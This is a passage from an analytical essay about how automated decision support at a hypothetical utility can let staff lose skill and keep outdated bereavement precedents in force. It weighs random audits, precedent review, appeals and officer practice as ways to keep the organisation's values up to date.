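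Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, tested whether people fail to develop a skill while software helps them. Participants in an online experiment solved logic puzzles. One group had predictions from a machine-learning system for the first half, then lost them without warning. The other group solved the same puzzles without help. The first group did worse once the support ended, and the size of the drop depended on how blindly participants had trusted the predictions.

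Bauer and colleagues point out that organisations are especially likely to need unaided human judgment when conditions change. A system trained on the old conditions stops working properly, and experienced people have to make the decisions until there is enough new data to retrain it. The same would be true after a change in values, because the system could learn the new values only from new human rulings.

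A newer puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), also found that people who had asked an AI for help did worse once they lost access to it. How much they had kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice programmers learned with or without AI assistance. Those who had it understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used it passively.

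The evidence from workplaces is less clear. Bauer and colleagues cite a case study of an IT company whose accountants relied on software for reporting fixed assets, and whose loss of skill became apparent only when they lost access to it. Bauer and colleagues also cite research on business software in Egypt that found no such loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of colonoscopies in which experienced doctors found adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that detection of advanced growths had not clearly declined.

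All these tasks had correct answers, so the studies don't show directly that people become worse at judging what is fair. It is plausible that they do, because fair judgment draws on experience of ordinary cases. An officer who has handled hundreds of overdue accounts knows how families usually recover after a death and can tell when one is struggling more than most. Officers have no such comparison if they see only the difficult cases that software escalates. *AI as Teammate* regards deskilling as fairly easy to detect, because people do worse on tests they used to pass, but the utility has no equivalent test of an officer's sense of fairness.

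Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that managers may notice the loss too late. The paper brings together existing research and adds no new data. In his account, plausible AI output convinces managers that they have replaced a human capability. They hire fewer people, newcomers have less chance to learn from experienced colleagues, and the organisation discovers what it has lost when something unusual happens. If the utility cut its ten welfare officers to two because fewer files reached them, it would also lose most of the people who might have disagreed about those files.

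### When a ruling outlives the views behind it

March also simulated a version in which each of the 30 facts about the world had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. Without staff turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then deteriorated until it was no better than chance. Everyone had come to share the same beliefs, so nobody held a different one that could be used to update the code.

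When 10% of members left each period and newcomers with random beliefs replaced them, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some disagreed with the code and happened to be right. March adds that this benefit would be much smaller if the organisation recruited people whose beliefs already resembled the code.

A stored precedent, with its facts and reasons, is part of the utility's code, and automation can prevent new staff from changing it. Suppose half the officers leave, and their replacements would give bereaved customers six months instead of the three set by precedent. If officers still decide these cases, their rulings will reflect the new view within weeks. But if the system applies the precedent without asking anyone, bereaved customers will still get three months, which reflects the views of people who no longer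 work there.

### What a random audit finds among 10,000 cases

Suppose the utility decides 10,000 cases a month, and the share that its system escalates falls from 10% to 2% as precedents accumulate. Officers then see 200 cases instead of 1,000, and the system decides the other 9,800. If opinion in the company later shifts so that 5% of those automated decisions are wrong by its current values, the system makes 490 wrong decisions a month. It escalates none of them, because its confidence depends on how closely each case matches past rulings, and those haven't changed.

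People can find such errors directly by auditing a random sample of the cases that the system decided without escalating. A 2% audit covers 196 of the 9,800 cases and finds about 10 wrong decisions. It also gives every case a chance of being reviewed, which satisfies the overlap assumption that a strict threshold violates.

Ten errors in a sample of 196 are enough to show a problem but not to measure it precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, or roughly 270 to 900 wrong decisions a month. Several months of audits would narrow the range. At £5 a review, the audit costs £980 a month, compared with the £4,000 the utility saves by escalating 800 fewer cases.

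The audit is less reliable for rare situations. If the shift in values affected only 50 customers a month, such as those with a partner in a care home, the month's sample would have a 36% chance of containing none of them. When one did appear, it might look like an isolated mistake. The utility can review more files from groups it suspects the system treats badly, but it should keep part of the sample random so that it can also find problems in groups it hasn't thought of.

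The standard auditors use to judge the decisions is just as important. If they check only whether the system followed its precedents, they may approve all 196 cases, because the system did what the precedents required. They also need to decide how they would handle each case today, before they see the system's decision. If automation bias led them to miss half of the wrong decisions, the audit would find about 5 and underestimate the problem by half.

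Officers will also disagree with some automated decisions even when nothing has changed, because they disagree with one another. The utility therefore needs to know the usual rate of disagreement before it can recognise a shift. If officers normally object to 3% of automated decisions, a monthly audit of 196 cases produces about 6 objections. A rise to 8% would produce about 16, which chance would rarely explain. Someone with authority over the policy then has to read those 16 files and decide whether the company's view has changed or only the views of a few officers.

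If the company corrected only the sampled cases, about 480 other customers would be left with decisions it no longer defends. An outdated precedent, like Meta's uncorrected bank entry, keeps producing the same result until someone changes it.

### How escalation could help an organisation learn

There is a good case that an organisation with an escalation system learns more than one in which staff decide everything. Before automation, the utility's officers might decide thousands of accounts a month, spending a few minutes on each and giving no reasons. If the officers who used to review 1,000 escalated files now receive 200, they have five times as long for each. They can write down their reasons, and anyone who compares the records can see when two officers have treated similar widows differently. When the head of customer welfare changes a precedent, the system can apply the new one to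 every customer the same day. A written policy could take months to change decisions across a large staff.

*The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) adds that discrepancies between people and machines can bring unspoken knowledge into the open. In its example, Giuseppe, the AI system of the plant-based food company NotCo, proposed a milk substitute containing dill, which turned out green. Everyone at the company knew that milk shouldn't be green, but no one had thought to include this in the system's data. The utility's officers might similarly discover what they believe about grief when they see a system pursue a widow for £340.

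Chatterji and colleagues rely on the history of one company, NotCo, whose routine differed importantly from the utility's. NotCo's chefs and food scientists made and tasted the formulas, testing more than a hundred recipes a month by 2021, so somebody was there to see the green milk. The utility's system makes 9,800 decisions that no officer sees, and nobody can learn from a discrepancy that stays among them. The example supports random audits at least as strongly as it supports escalation.

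Both sides may be right about different cases. Escalation can improve an organisation's thinking about the situations its system flags as difficult, while leaving its thinking about all other situations unchanged. The utility could develop carefully argued rules on bereavement over several years and never consider care homes.

### Practice, reopened precedents and appeals

The utility's random audit can also keep officers in practice. If all ten officers share the work, each decides about 20 ordinary files a month without seeing the system's answer. *AI as Teammate* calls restoring lost practice the most straightforward remedy for deskilling in principle, and the puzzle experiment's finding about independent reasoning is consistent with this. Neither establishes how many files an officer would need to decide to stay in practice. Rotating people in from other teams, such as complaints or customer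 service, could also add views that differ from the code, as newcomers do in March's simulation.

Changing the software is another option. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant when feedback prompted them to think about how they were using it. It also cites earlier findings that assistants which withhold answers can prevent a loss of performance, although such assistants had not produced better results than working without AI.

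An organisation can correct rulings whose reasons no longer apply by reopening precedents. Renewing an expired precedent can become a formality, so a better check is to remove the outcome from the original file and give it to several officers who had no part in the ruling. If most of them would now decide the case differently, the precedent should go back to the head of customer welfare. Reviewing old answers made Vigil, ByteDance's support agent, more accurate, but its answers were mostly technical, which made them easier to test than value judgements.

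Frequently reopening precedents also has drawbacks. Customers and staff need to know what to expect, and Sturm's simulations suggest that too much adjustment can harm learning when the system is capable and staff are exploring. The simulations can't show whether the utility should review its precedents every year or every month.

Appeals bring in people whom the company didn't select. If all 490 wrong decisions were too harsh and one in twenty of the affected customers appealed, staff would receive about 25 cases a month, more than the audit finds. But customers appeal only if they know about the decision, think it harmed them and have the energy to challenge it, and a grieving customer may simply pay. Nobody appeals against excessive leniency, though other customers may bear the cost, so appeals can push a policy towards leniency. They are useful for finding problems but can't replace a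 random sample for measuring them.

None of the evidence for these remedies establishes that they keep an organisation's values up to date. PwC's random sample at British Gas exposed failures that the company's own queue would have missed, and successful appeals over the Colombian cartoon showed that a banked ruling was wrong. Both examples come from real organisations, but they tested compliance with existing rules. The evidence that staff turnover helps in a changing world comes from March's simulation, and the evidence on practice comes mainly from tasks with correct answers.

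### Measuring whether values change

Field studies of learning between people and machines usually have an easier outcome to measure. *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021) examined a firm where traders received advice from a machine-learning system that also learned from their trades. Sturm's thesis, which gives a fuller account, reports that performance was better while advice was available than before. The traders tried a wider range of strategies than the system did, especially in difficult markets, and retraining the system on their trades changed its advice. Sturm attributes part of the benefit to the traders staying active, because the system could explore only the strategies and market variables that people had chosen for it.

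That supports keeping experienced people at work, but value judgments have no equivalent of trading results to show which decisions were right. The study also covers only one firm and compares periods instead of randomly assigning the advice. Its authors call for research in more subjective fields, such as health care and the public sector.

Allegheny County's records span a longer period and show how investigation rates changed after the county introduced the screening tool, but not whether the county changed its view of what counts as neglect. Many of the call screeners had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, so their decisions are weak evidence of how people who have only ever worked with a score would decide.

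Sturm notes that effects on a whole organisation are difficult to observe, which largely limits current research to theory. A direct measurement of value learning would have to separate changes in the cases, in what staff think, and in what the system does, which ordinary records mix together.

The utility could do this on a small scale with a fixed set of 100 old files. Each year, several officers would decide the files without seeing the earlier rulings, and so would the current system. Because the files stay the same, a change in the officers' answers would reflect a change in the officers or their views. If the officers' answer moved from three months to six and the system's stayed at three, the utility would know that its software had fallen behind. If neither changed for ten years, the officers might be content with the rule or might merely have learned it from the system. Comparing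 their answers with those of new recruits who had not yet been taught the precedents would help the utility tell which.
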